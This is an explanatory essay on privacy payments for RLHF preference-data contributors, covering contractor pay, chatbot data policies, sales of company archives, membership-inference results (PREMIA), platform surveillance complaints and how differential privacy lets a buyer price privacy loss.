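# Paying people for preference data when contributing it costs them privacy

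## How preference data is collected and paid for

Preference data records which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged better, together with the prompt (the question or request) and the answers that person saw. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train on these records so that their models give answers people like. Contributors, the people who supply the judgments with or without pay, give up privacy as well as time. If someone keeps preferring one sort of answer about abortion, antidepressants or prayer, others can guess at her politics, health or faith. Since about 2011, economists and computer scientists have studied how a buyer of personal data could pay people for this loss of privacy, separately from any wage. Preference data fits their theory awkwardly because the price a buyer offers also affects who contributes, and therefore whose preferences the model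 learns.

Developers need human judgments because most people can tell which of two answers is more tactful, but nobody can write down a formula for a tactful answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, current version September 2026), describes the basic method. The developer first trains a language model that can follow questions, then collects preference data and uses it to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. In early 2023, researchers working on the later stages of training focused mostly on this method. Developers now also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, and use models in place of people to grade answers. Human preference data is used mainly for style and for what Lambert calls "subtle human preferences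 that are hard to quantify".

### From a choice to a score

For example, a contributor might see the prompt "My father has stopped his chemotherapy. Should I try to change his mind?" with two answers. Answer A explains how to persuade him, and answer B explains how to support his decision. The contributor picks B, and the developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice.

Some developers ask people to choose between two answers, while others ask them to score or rank a whole batch, then break the results down into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts in 2022 and had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Meta collected more than a million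 two-way comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 2023. Contractors usually work from detailed instructions about which styles or values to favour, and Lambert and his co-authors ask whether they follow those instructions or their own values. This also matters for privacy, because a choice dictated by the instructions reveals little about the person making it.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers B is

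P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.8, the gap is 0.8, and the formula predicts that 69 percent of people will choose B. *HPS* (2025), a paper on preference training, gives the training penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, added up over all comparisons. A contributor who picks B adds 0.37 to the penalty. One who picks A adds 1.17 and pushes the two scores more than twice as hard, because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

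With many contributors, the score gap settles at the logarithm of the odds among those who answered. If 690 of 1,000 people choose B, the best-fitting gap is ln(690/310), which is 0.8 again. People who never took part don't affect it. The fit is also not close for individuals. In the published work that Lambert and colleagues surveyed, reward models agreed with people in roughly 60 to 75 percent of cases.

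Direct preference optimisation, a widely used shortcut, skips the separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the language model and compares the probability that each model gives an answer. The answer's score is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the frozen copy's. The Bradley-Terry formula and the penalty stay the same, but each comparison now changes the language model directly. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a score gap of 0.8 means that training has shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, changing each word's probability by about 4 percent in a 200-word answer is enough to produce a shift that large.

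### Contractors

Many of the comparisons come from contractors, whom AI developers reach through intermediary firms. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on contact in 2025 with over 200 data workers on four continents and on more than 50 long interviews, many of them with people working for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. One British contractor started at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduces the rate to $11.25 before accounting for Outlier's lower overtime rates. Other contractors estimated that, counting all unpaid work, they earned around $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. A contractor in India spent about three days on the task described above, comparing two models' answers to a prompt, and had earned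 perhaps $20 to $30 when Outlier suspended the account for a breach of policy, but received none of the money.

These interviews are weak evidence about average pay, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, says that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year, which would average thousands of dollars each. The interviews are more useful on the terms of the work, because the accounts are consistent with one another and with Outlier's own documents. Outlier does not guarantee work, and contractors may turn down any task. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and an on-screen timer records their hours. The projects run under code names, so most contractors do not know which developer will receive their judgments and have little information for deciding whether to refuse a task.

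The pay rates that AlgorithmWatch describes vary by project and with the time a task takes. None of the pay terms it describes depends on what an answer discloses, so someone comparing replies about chemotherapy isn't entitled to more pay than someone comparing replies about pasta, unless the chemotherapy project has a higher rate.

### Chatbot users

Chatbot users supply judgments as a by-product of getting help, such as when they press a thumbs-up button or pick one of two drafts. Lambert and colleagues also mention indirect signals that developers may treat as preferences, including repeating a question and closing the tab.

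Jennifer King and her team at Stanford University read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six companies train on users' chats by default (Stanford HAI, *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, 2025). Only some let users opt out. Some keep the chats indefinitely, and some allow staff to read them. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. King's team found that the policies lacked essential detail. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these chats become preference comparisons.

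Business customers get different terms from individual users. *The great personal data training pipeline* (Wall, 2026), written for a company that sells a privacy-minded assistant, quotes the terms as of September 2026. OpenAI "may use your content to train our models" if the user is an individual, but does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic trains on consumer chats while a setting is on and exempts business use. Outside Europe, Google trains on the text that software developers send to its models through the free version of its programming interface. It does not train on text sent through the paid version.

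Users get no money for any of this. The chatbot, often free, counts as payment only if they would lose something by refusing to share their chats. When a user can switch training off and keep the same service, the company gives her nothing for her chats and relies on her leaving the default alone. Where a company offers no opt-out, the service does act as payment, but nobody states the rate, and it is the same for a person discussing recipes and a person discussing a miscarriage. Google's two versions come closest to putting a price on privacy, since a developer who objects to training can pay to switch versions. But the fee also buys higher usage limits, so it is a poor measure of what privacy is worth to anyone.

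### People and firms that sell existing files

A third source of data grew quickly in 2026: emails, chat logs, code and recordings that people made for other purposes. Buyers want them mainly to train agents, AI systems that carry out office tasks by themselves. The files contain few tidy comparisons of two answers, but they record which draft a manager accepted and which proposed fix an engineer rejected. Their prices also show what buyers will pay for material full of personal detail.

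The largest sale on record is of data from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. On 17 November, a bankruptcy judge let Google buy the data for $10 million (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Based on early estimates of 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, the price was less than two cents per item. A later court filing, cited in SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), lists about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million other files, which puts the price well under half a cent per item. The sale also includes booking and frequent-flyer information, so it covers passengers as well as staff (Broderick, 2026, *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*).

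Spirit's flight attendants could object because they had a union. The union went to court, 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal, and Google made concessions. According to Smalley, Google left out health data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents, agreed to remove identifying details under an independent assessor's supervision, and promised not to try to re-identify anyone. These concessions reduce the privacy loss but don't pay for what remains. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy start-up, warned that someone could still connect the data points whenever a copy is licensed or stolen.

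Smaller firms sell data too. Keelan Miskell, who closed his crypto start-up in 2026, received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its workspace data, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news digest. His broker, SimpleClosure, had handled over 150 such deals. The data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the chats, documents and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a start-up that HubSpot was acquiring, but Warmly's chief executive turned it down, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article by the Chinese news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press). The same article reports that Protege, an intermediary, handled deals worth $100 million or more in 2026 up to August, compared with about $30 million in the same period a year before.

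In all these cases the firm decides whether to sell and keeps the money. Stenlund (2026) points out in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* that the employees who wrote the messages may not even hear of the sale. The price depends on what the buyer needs. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, Nick Heiner of Surge AI, one of the buyers, told the magazine that varied and searching conversations make an archive so much more valuable that one firm's Slack messages may sell for more than everything a duller firm has to offer. Candor probably both raises a conversation's value to a buyer and makes the people who wrote it mind losing it, but the extra money goes to the seller.

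Lawmakers have begun to propose bans. A bill in Washington state would stop employers from selling workers' messages for AI training, even with names removed. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complains that employers may now treat the messages "like scrap metal" (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). European law is already stricter. When SpaceX considered buying customer records from failed start-ups, Constantin (2026) noted in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that a defunct company in Europe cannot sell data it never had a right to.

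Individuals occasionally receive offers directly. In June 2026 Google invited some app developers to sell copies of their code while keeping the rights to it. SmarterArticles could not establish the price. A buyer also approached a journalist, who describes the meeting in Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (2026). These people can at least refuse for themselves, though a reporter's notes also contain what other people told her.

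### What a payment for privacy would be

A privacy payment compensates a contributor for what her data reveals about her, on terms she accepts beforehand. It should rise with how much the data reveals and how much she minds. In the simplest model, economists write her cost as v times ε, where ε (epsilon) is the size of the privacy loss and v, her privacy valuation, is her cost in money per unit of privacy loss.

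A privacy payment compensates contributors for what the buyer and its staff learn about them in ordinary use of the data, and for what the buyer's model sometimes retains. A wage pays for time and skill, and does not depend on how revealing the contributor's judgments are. A royalty gives the contributor a share of what the buyer earns from the data, so a useful but harmless set of comparisons could bring in a large royalty and almost no privacy payment. Damages are owed after someone has broken a promise or a law, whereas a privacy payment is due even if the buyer keeps every promise.

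Suppose an hour of comparisons pays $15, and two people would each do the work for $12 if their answers disclosed nothing about them. The first does not mind disclosure and comes out $3 ahead. The second would want another $6 for what his answers reveal, so he turns the work down and would accept only if it paid $18.

Wages must already compensate contractors to some extent for their loss of privacy, just as dangerous jobs pay extra, because Outlier would have to raise its rates if enough contractors minded. But a single rate only just compensates the last person it attracts, so it overpays everyone who minds less and doesn't attract anyone who minds more. Chatbot users are paid nothing, so they get no such compensation. To do better, a buyer would have to know how much a given set of comparisons discloses, and to whom.

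## What contributors reveal, and to whom

A contributor's privacy loss is what an observer can learn about her only because she contributed. It depends on what the observer sees, which could be a single choice, the prompt, the pattern across many choices, or her identity. The platform that hires her, the people who review chats, the developer who buys the data, and a stranger who types questions into the finished model all see different things.

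### One contributor and three subjects

Suppose a contractor named Nadia compares pairs of answers to prompts about abortion. The platform supplies the prompts, so an observer can learn about her views only from her choices. He initially thinks she is as likely to oppose legal abortion as to support it. Suppose also that opponents pick the more disapproving answer 60 percent of the time and supporters 40 percent, since people also choose for accuracy and tone. One disapproving choice then raises his estimate that she is an opponent only from 50 to 60 percent. Each further disapproving choice multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each approving choice divides them by 1.5. If she picks the disapproving answer in eight of ten comparisons, the odds reach 1.5^6, or about 11 to 1, and his estimate rises to 92 percent. This calculation assumes that the ten choices are independent, and it fails if the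 project's instructions told her which kind of answer to prefer.

On the depression project, Nadia writes the prompts herself. One reads, "I've stopped taking my antidepressants. How do I tell my sister?" This prompt reveals far more about her than her choice between the two answers does. An observer can't be sure it is true, because contractors make up situations as part of their job, but could be more confident if a chatbot user asked the same thing.

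In the religion project, her ratings on fasting, Saturday work and blood transfusions fit a small denomination with few members in her town. A neighbour who knew what she did for a living might recognise her from the ratings alone, so deleting her name from the file would not be enough to hide her. The platform has her name and can connect all three projects.

Nadia's privacy cost depends on the observer. She may not care that a reviewer abroad reads about her antidepressants if he will never learn who she is. But she may care a great deal that the platform knows, because it decides whether she gets work. The simple formula for her cost, v times ε, does not account for this difference. Her privacy valuation v would need a separate value for each observer, and probably for each subject too.

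### What a stranger can learn from the trained model

Someone who can only query the trained model never sees Nadia's records, but if he already holds a record, he may be able to check whether the developer trained on it. This check, called membership inference, works because a model usually fits the records it was trained on more closely than similar ones it wasn't trained on. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a developer collected its comparisons from patients at a depression clinic, anyone who confirms that Nadia's record was among them learns that she was a patient.

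Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built a membership test for preference data and named it PREMIA. The attacker needs the prompt, both answers and access to two models: the trained model and a reference model, ideally a copy from just before preference training. For each answer, he divides the probability that the trained model gives it by the probability that the reference model gives it. Training on a pair should push this ratio up for the chosen answer and down for the rejected one. To test the whole pair, he subtracts:

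Δρ = π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) − π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)

Here π is a probability under the trained model and π_ref is a probability under the reference model. If the trained model is three times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the difference between the ratios is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the attacker guesses that the developer used the pair.

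Feng and colleagues tested PREMIA on open models from the GPT-2, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They trained models on each of two datasets, using both direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. One dataset contained pairs of answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, with the answer that had more votes marked as preferred. The other contained pairs of texts based on IMDB film reviews, with the more positive text marked as preferred. They measured how often PREMIA ranked a pair from the training data above a pair the model had not seen. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

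| Model | Stack Overflow, direct optimisation | Stack Overflow, reinforcement learning | Film reviews, direct optimisation | Film reviews, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Knowing both answers helped the attacker considerably. With only the chosen answer, PREMIA scored 0.80 on the directly optimised Mistral model, and older membership tests scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

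How often the attacker is right when he flags a pair depends on how many of his pairs the developer used, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean that he is right 93 percent of the time. Suppose he holds 1,000 pairs, the scores of used and unused pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and he sets the threshold so that he wrongly flags 1 percent of the unused ones. If the developer used 10 of the pairs, he correctly flags about 4 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others. If the developer used 500, he correctly flags about 200 and wrongly flags 5. The attack therefore works much better for someone who already has reason to suspect that a record was used. If the attack's score is 0.52, he does hardly better than chance in either case.

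The gap between the training methods comes from what the language model trains on. In reinforcement learning, only the reward model trains on Nadia's pair, and the language model learns from the reward model's scores of new answers. Direct preference optimisation directly raises the probability of the answer she chose and lowers that of the one she rejected, and PREMIA measures these changes. Feng and colleagues support this explanation with a proof that a model leaks more when it fits its training data more closely and when the dataset is smaller, though the proof relies on strong simplifications, including leaving out the term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

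In Feng and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning was more private than direct optimisation and no worse in quality. On the Stack Overflow data, Mistral's answers scored −0.77 on average after reinforcement learning and −1.04 after direct optimisation. This comparison is probably biased towards reinforcement learning, because the scores came from a reward model and reinforcement learning trains a model to score well on one. Feng and colleagues attacked only the language models, but the reward model is also trained directly on the preference pairs, so anyone who obtained it could try to attack it instead.

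The film reviews leaked less because the task was easy. After a fifth of a pass through the data, Mistral could tell chosen from rejected texts more than 90 percent of the time, which took little memorising of particular pairs. People with unusual views may be more exposed, because a choice that other people's choices don't predict changes the model more and so may be easier to detect. The study can't show whether this happens, since its preferences came from vote counts and positive wording, not the judgments of identifiable people.

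It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial chatbots. The attacker needs exact probabilities from both models, which he can get when a developer publishes the models. The reference model doesn't have to be an exact match. When the researchers used the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model as the reference for the 7-billion one, and vice versa, PREMIA still scored 0.88 and 0.86 on Stack Overflow pairs. But ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude have no earlier copy to compare with, and Feng and colleagues say that closed models call for different attacks. The models they tested are also tiny by the standards of late 2026. Their results are good evidence that preference data can leak and that the training method matters, but we can infer little from them about how much today's commercial models leak.

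### What platforms record about contractors

Platforms see far more about contributors than a stranger with a chatbot does. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (noyb, 2026) reports that noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed five complaints on 27 October 2026 against Scale AI, which runs the Outlier platform. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each complaint is on behalf of one Outlier worker and makes the same three accusations under European data protection law. noyb alleges that Scale let outside companies track people at work, made them go through repeated face checks run by the verification firm Persona, and ignored workers' requests to see their own data.

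The trackers belong to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and noyb says they send out internet addresses, identifiers and details of the page a contributor has open. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, up to 19 trackers follow contributors, and some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group, found that it could turn these records into a video of a whole work session. If that is right, anyone with Nadia's file could see which answer on abortion she picked and how long she hesitated.

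DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a group that analyses software on behalf of gig workers, had published their own report, *Surveillance at scale*, on 15 October. It draws on 35 interviews and a technical analysis that found 16 tracking tools. According to *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026), the researchers concluded that the tools passed data to social networks and to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, without valid consent. Interviewees said they often had to hand over biometric data (measurements of the face or body), according to *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026). Both groups also helped noyb with its complaints, so the report and the complaints should count as one body of evidence.

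Scale told the news site The Register that the accusations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices and asks contributors to consent. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale also says it neither sells contributors' personal data nor uses it to train customers' models. No regulator had found any wrongdoing when that article appeared on 3 November. *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Outlier has 900,000 workers, but nobody has established how many of them Scale tracked.

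Scale acknowledges some of this collection in its own documents. Popular AI reports that Outlier's March 2026 privacy policy lets Scale collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last contact, and share personal information with advertising networks for marketing. On some projects, Scale also takes a screenshot of the contributor's screen about once a minute, which can capture other browser tabs and private notifications. Scale normally deletes the screenshots after seven days, but it can keep video for 90.

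Contributors who refuse this monitoring can stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid sessions on the projects that require it. In its notice to contributors, Scale says that its legal ground for screen monitoring under European law is its "legitimate interests" rather than their consent. That ground requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights. Part of Nadia's pay for a monitored session in effect compensates her for letting Scale watch her screen. Scale doesn't offer her the same session unmonitored at a lower rate, so nobody can tell how large that part is.

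The observers may also overlap. Meta, which owns Facebook, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025 and buys contributors' judgments as a Scale customer. If noyb is right about the trackers, Meta also receives data about contributors while they work.

### Why platforms check identity

Scale says its checks and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and make sure it pays people correctly. Fraud does occur on Outlier, which pays people in richer countries more for the same work. This makes a European or American account valuable to someone elsewhere, and according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, people buy, sell and rent such accounts through Facebook and WhatsApp groups.

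AlgorithmWatch's reporters went into these groups under false names. One posed as a Spaniard, and a man with a Kenyan phone number asked for his personal details. The man then began to open an Outlier account through a residential proxy, a service that made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. Another seller offered an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. He took $100, demanded $50 more and never delivered the account. When the reporters advertised for someone to work on a European account for 40 percent of the earnings, six people in Kenya talked to them about the work. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half.

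Many of these informants were swindlers or had something to sell, so their boasts are not reliable evidence of the trade's size. One man's claim that he got ten accounts a day is hard to believe without more proof. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which, if true, suggests that the checks catch some people.

For preference data, a false identity does more damage than overpayment. A developer that wants to know how people in Spain judge answers about abortion could unknowingly train on the judgments of someone in Nairobi. A single check at sign-up won't catch an owner who passes it and then hands the account to someone else, which gives platforms a reason to repeat the face scans. But they don't have to pass the result on. Outlier could confirm that Nadia lives where she says she does and give the developer only a code number. It is harder to see how preventing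 fraud could justify telling an advertising network which page she has open.

### Who reads chatbot conversations

Strangers may read what people write to a chatbot. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for Project Lily, a review programme that Cox uncovered. A contractor reads a real conversation, summarises what the user wanted, and then rates and criticises several possible replies. Both people lose some privacy, because the record contains the user's prompt and the contractor's judgements, but OpenAI pays only the contractor.

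The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes the person's past uses of ChatGPT and may include where she lives. If Nadia typed her question about antidepressants into ChatGPT, a contractor might read it next to a note on her religion and home town. OpenAI says that it first runs conversations through a program that removes personal information, but it acknowledges that the program can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. It tells contractors to report any personal information they come across. Some of the users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, so they evidently did not expect a human reader.

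Other developers use human readers too. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews chats from users who turn on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users about its human readers, but pointed to a help page after his article came out. In September 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. Constantin points out that OpenAI must therefore tell European users about the contractors, even though it hides usernames from them.

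### What protecting the trained model would cover

Differential privacy is the strongest protection a developer could apply to the trained model. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, so the model would behave almost the same whether or not Nadia had contributed, and a stranger could learn little about her through membership inference. If the guarantee covers each comparison separately rather than everything she supplied, the protection weakens as she contributes more, which matters because the pattern across many choices reveals her views.

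No privacy guarantee on the model changes what other people saw before training began. Even if the developer never trained a model, the platform would have Nadia's name, her face and a record of her choices, the contractor would have read her prompt, and the developer would hold the raw data. To reduce these losses, companies have to collect less data, delete it sooner, keep names separate from ratings and let fewer people read the prompts.

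A payment tied to the ε of the trained model would compensate a contractor like Nadia only for what strangers can learn from the model. That is probably the smallest of her privacy losses, particularly if the developer uses reinforcement learning and keeps the reward model to itself. Protection can begin earlier if her computer randomly changes some of her choices before sending them. The platform could then draw only weaker conclusions from her ratings on abortion, but it would still have her identity papers and the prompts she wrote.

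## Differential privacy as a quantity that can be priced

A buyer who wants to pay for privacy loss has to measure it without guessing what every future observer will know or do. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors proposed in 2006, makes this possible. It applies to a procedure that turns people's data into a result, such as a program that trains a reward model. The procedure has to include randomness, so that the same data can lead to different results. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result.

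Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A procedure A is ε-differentially private for her if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S]

The two datasets can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. If ε is 0, her data has no effect on the result. At ε = 0.01, her data can make a result up to about 1 percent more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8, almost 3,000 times as likely. Many practical training methods meet a slightly looser version of the limit, which adds a tiny number δ (often 0.00001) to the right-hand side. δ is roughly the chance that the limit fails.

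Differential privacy also limits what people can infer from results. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, prove that seeing the result can change an observer's odds about a person's choice by at most a factor of e^ε. An observer who starts at 50 percent can reach at most 62 percent at ε = 0.5, 73 percent at ε = 1 and 95 percent at ε = 3. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 percent, so the guarantee is weak.

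### From ε to dollars

No one can weaken the guarantee by processing the result further, unless they go back to the raw data. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) uses this fact to put a price on ε. If a reward model is ε-differentially private, one person's contribution changes the chance that the model leads to any later event, such as a sales call during dinner or a refusal of health insurance, by at most a factor of e^ε. A contributor can therefore limit her loss without knowing who will use the model or how.

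Let u(x) be what a future event x is worth to her, counted from the worst possible outcome so that it is never negative. Each event is at most e^ε times as likely with her data as without it. Multiplying each probability by u(x) and adding up gives

expected u with her data ≤ e^ε × expected u without her data

and, by the same reasoning in the other direction, her expected u is at least e^−ε times what it would have been. Contributing can therefore change her prospects by no more than (e^ε − 1) times their value without her data. Ghosh and Roth call that value v and write her cost as (e^ε − 1)v. For small ε this is close to vε, the simple formula for a privacy payment.

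Strictly, v covers Nadia's whole future, but the argument is easier to apply to one harm at a time. Suppose she already has a 1 percent risk of losing a job because her employer suspects her views on abortion, and the loss would cost her $20,000. Her expected loss, v, is then $200. If she contributes at ε = 0.01, the risk rises to at most 1.01 percent, so her expected loss rises by at most $2, which is v times ε.

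The approximation gets worse as ε grows. At ε = 1 the exact formula gives $344 and the simple one $200. At ε = 8 the exact formula gives almost $600,000, although Nadia has only $20,000 at stake, because the formula doesn't cap the probability at 1. Ghosh and Roth consider only values of ε below 1. Their results also hold for cost curves that aren't straight lines, such as v times ε squared, provided that someone with a higher cost than another person at one level of ε has a higher cost at every level.

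### One comparison or one person

Privacy losses add up. If two procedures use the same person's data, one at ε = 0.2 and the other at ε = 0.3, together they are differentially private at ε = 0.5. The same applies when one procedure uses many of a person's comparisons. If Nadia makes 300 comparisons and the developer protects each at ε = 0.01, the guarantee for Nadia as a person is only ε = 3.

At $2 per comparison, the developer would pay her $600. But at ε = 3, her risk of losing the job could rise from 1 percent to 20 percent, an expected loss of about $3,800. She would come near that worst case only if all 300 choices pointed to the same fact about her, as choices about abortion might but choices about pasta, poetry and spreadsheets probably wouldn't. A buyer who pays by the comparison should therefore account for her cumulative privacy loss instead of treating each comparison as her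 first.

An ε means little unless the developer specifies which data it covers. Label-level protection covers one choice between two answers and treats the prompt and the answers as public. That is reasonable when the developer takes the prompts from a published dataset, but not when a contributor writes about her own antidepressants. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) therefore protects the whole record: prompt, answers and choice. Its example is a chatbot user who mentions his age, job, region and early Parkinson's disease in one message.

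User-level protection covers everything a person contributed, or at least all her choices. It is the only one of these guarantees that limits what an observer can learn from the pattern across Nadia's ratings. If a developer offers her label-level protection at ε = 1 and she makes 300 comparisons, the guarantee for all her choices together could be as weak as ε = 300, which gives her practically no protection.

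### Randomising a single choice

With central privacy, a trusted collector sees the true choices and adds noise to the results it computes from them. With local privacy, the contributor's own device adds noise to each choice before anyone else sees it.

The standard local method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner described in 1965. Nadia picks one of two answers. Her computer reports her true choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise reports the other answer. It is therefore e^ε times as likely to report her true choice as the other answer, which is the largest ratio the definition allows. The probability of reporting her true choice is 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.62 at ε = 0.5.

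In the earlier abortion example, eight disapproving choices out of ten raised an observer's estimate that Nadia was an opponent to 92 percent. If her computer randomises each choice at ε = 1, opponents produce a disapproving report 54.6 percent of the time instead of 60, and supporters 45.4 percent instead of 40. Eight disapproving reports out of ten then raise the estimate only to 75 percent.

The developer can correct for the noise on average, because he knows how often the computers flip a choice. Suppose 690 of 1,000 people prefer answer B. At ε = 1 about 588 of the reports will favour B, and a reward model that took them at face value would learn a score gap of 0.35 instead of 0.80. To correct this, the developer subtracts the 26.9 percent of reports that would favour B even if nobody preferred it. He then divides by 0.462, the difference between the chances of a true and a false report:

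(0.588 − 0.269) / 0.462 = 0.69

Dividing by 0.462 also makes the random error in the reports 2.16 times as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the developer needs 2.16², or about 4.7, times as many contributors for the same precision. At ε = 0.5, the factor is about 17. These factors apply when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 90 percent of people prefer one answer, the factor at ε = 1 is about 11, because a lopsided split normally takes fewer people to measure and the noise removes that advantage.

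Central privacy costs the developer much less. The collector counts the true choices and adds one random number, with an average size of 1/ε, to the total. At ε = 1 the count is typically wrong by about one person, which hardly matters among 1,000. The table shows how many contributors the developer would need to match the precision of 1,000 unprotected ones on an evenly divided question, and what he would pay them for privacy at v times ε, assuming a mild question for which v is only $2.

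| ε | Contributors, local | Privacy payments, local | Contributors, central | Privacy payments, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401,000 | $80,000 | 1,525 | $305 |
| 0.5 | 16,700 | $16,700 | 1,031 | $1,031 |
| 1 | 4,700 | $9,400 | 1,008 | $2,016 |

With central privacy, stronger protection lowers the total paid for privacy, because each contributor gives up less and the developer needs few extra people. With local privacy, it raises the total, because halving ε halves each payment but roughly quadruples the number of contributors. The developer must also pay every contributor a wage. A price of v times ε therefore gives a buyer who relies on randomised response a reason to prefer weak protection. The comparison favours central privacy, though, because it leaves out any payment contributors may want for letting the collector hold their true choices.

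### What theory says about training

A reward model has to estimate many numbers, not a single percentage. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, analysed a simple reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of d features, under label-level protection. Without any protection, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Local privacy adds an error of the order of

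1/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n)

and central privacy adds one of the order of

poly(d) / (εn)

where poly(d) is a power of d. Their proofs leave its exact size open, somewhere between √d and d√d. For local privacy they also showed that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor, as long as the scores stay within a fixed range.

If the developer collects four times as many comparisons, the ordinary error and the error added by local privacy both fall by half, while the error added by central privacy falls by three quarters. Central privacy therefore adds almost nothing to the error in a large enough dataset, while local privacy keeps adding the same proportion however much data the developer buys. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their methods only on artificial data, with up to 10,000 comparisons. As expected, the error was smallest without privacy protection, larger with central privacy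 and largest with local privacy.

A developer cares less about the weights than about the chatbot he trains with them. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, studied the usual form of this training, with a penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. With local privacy and a fixed dataset, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of the order of

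1 / ((e^ε − 1)² n)

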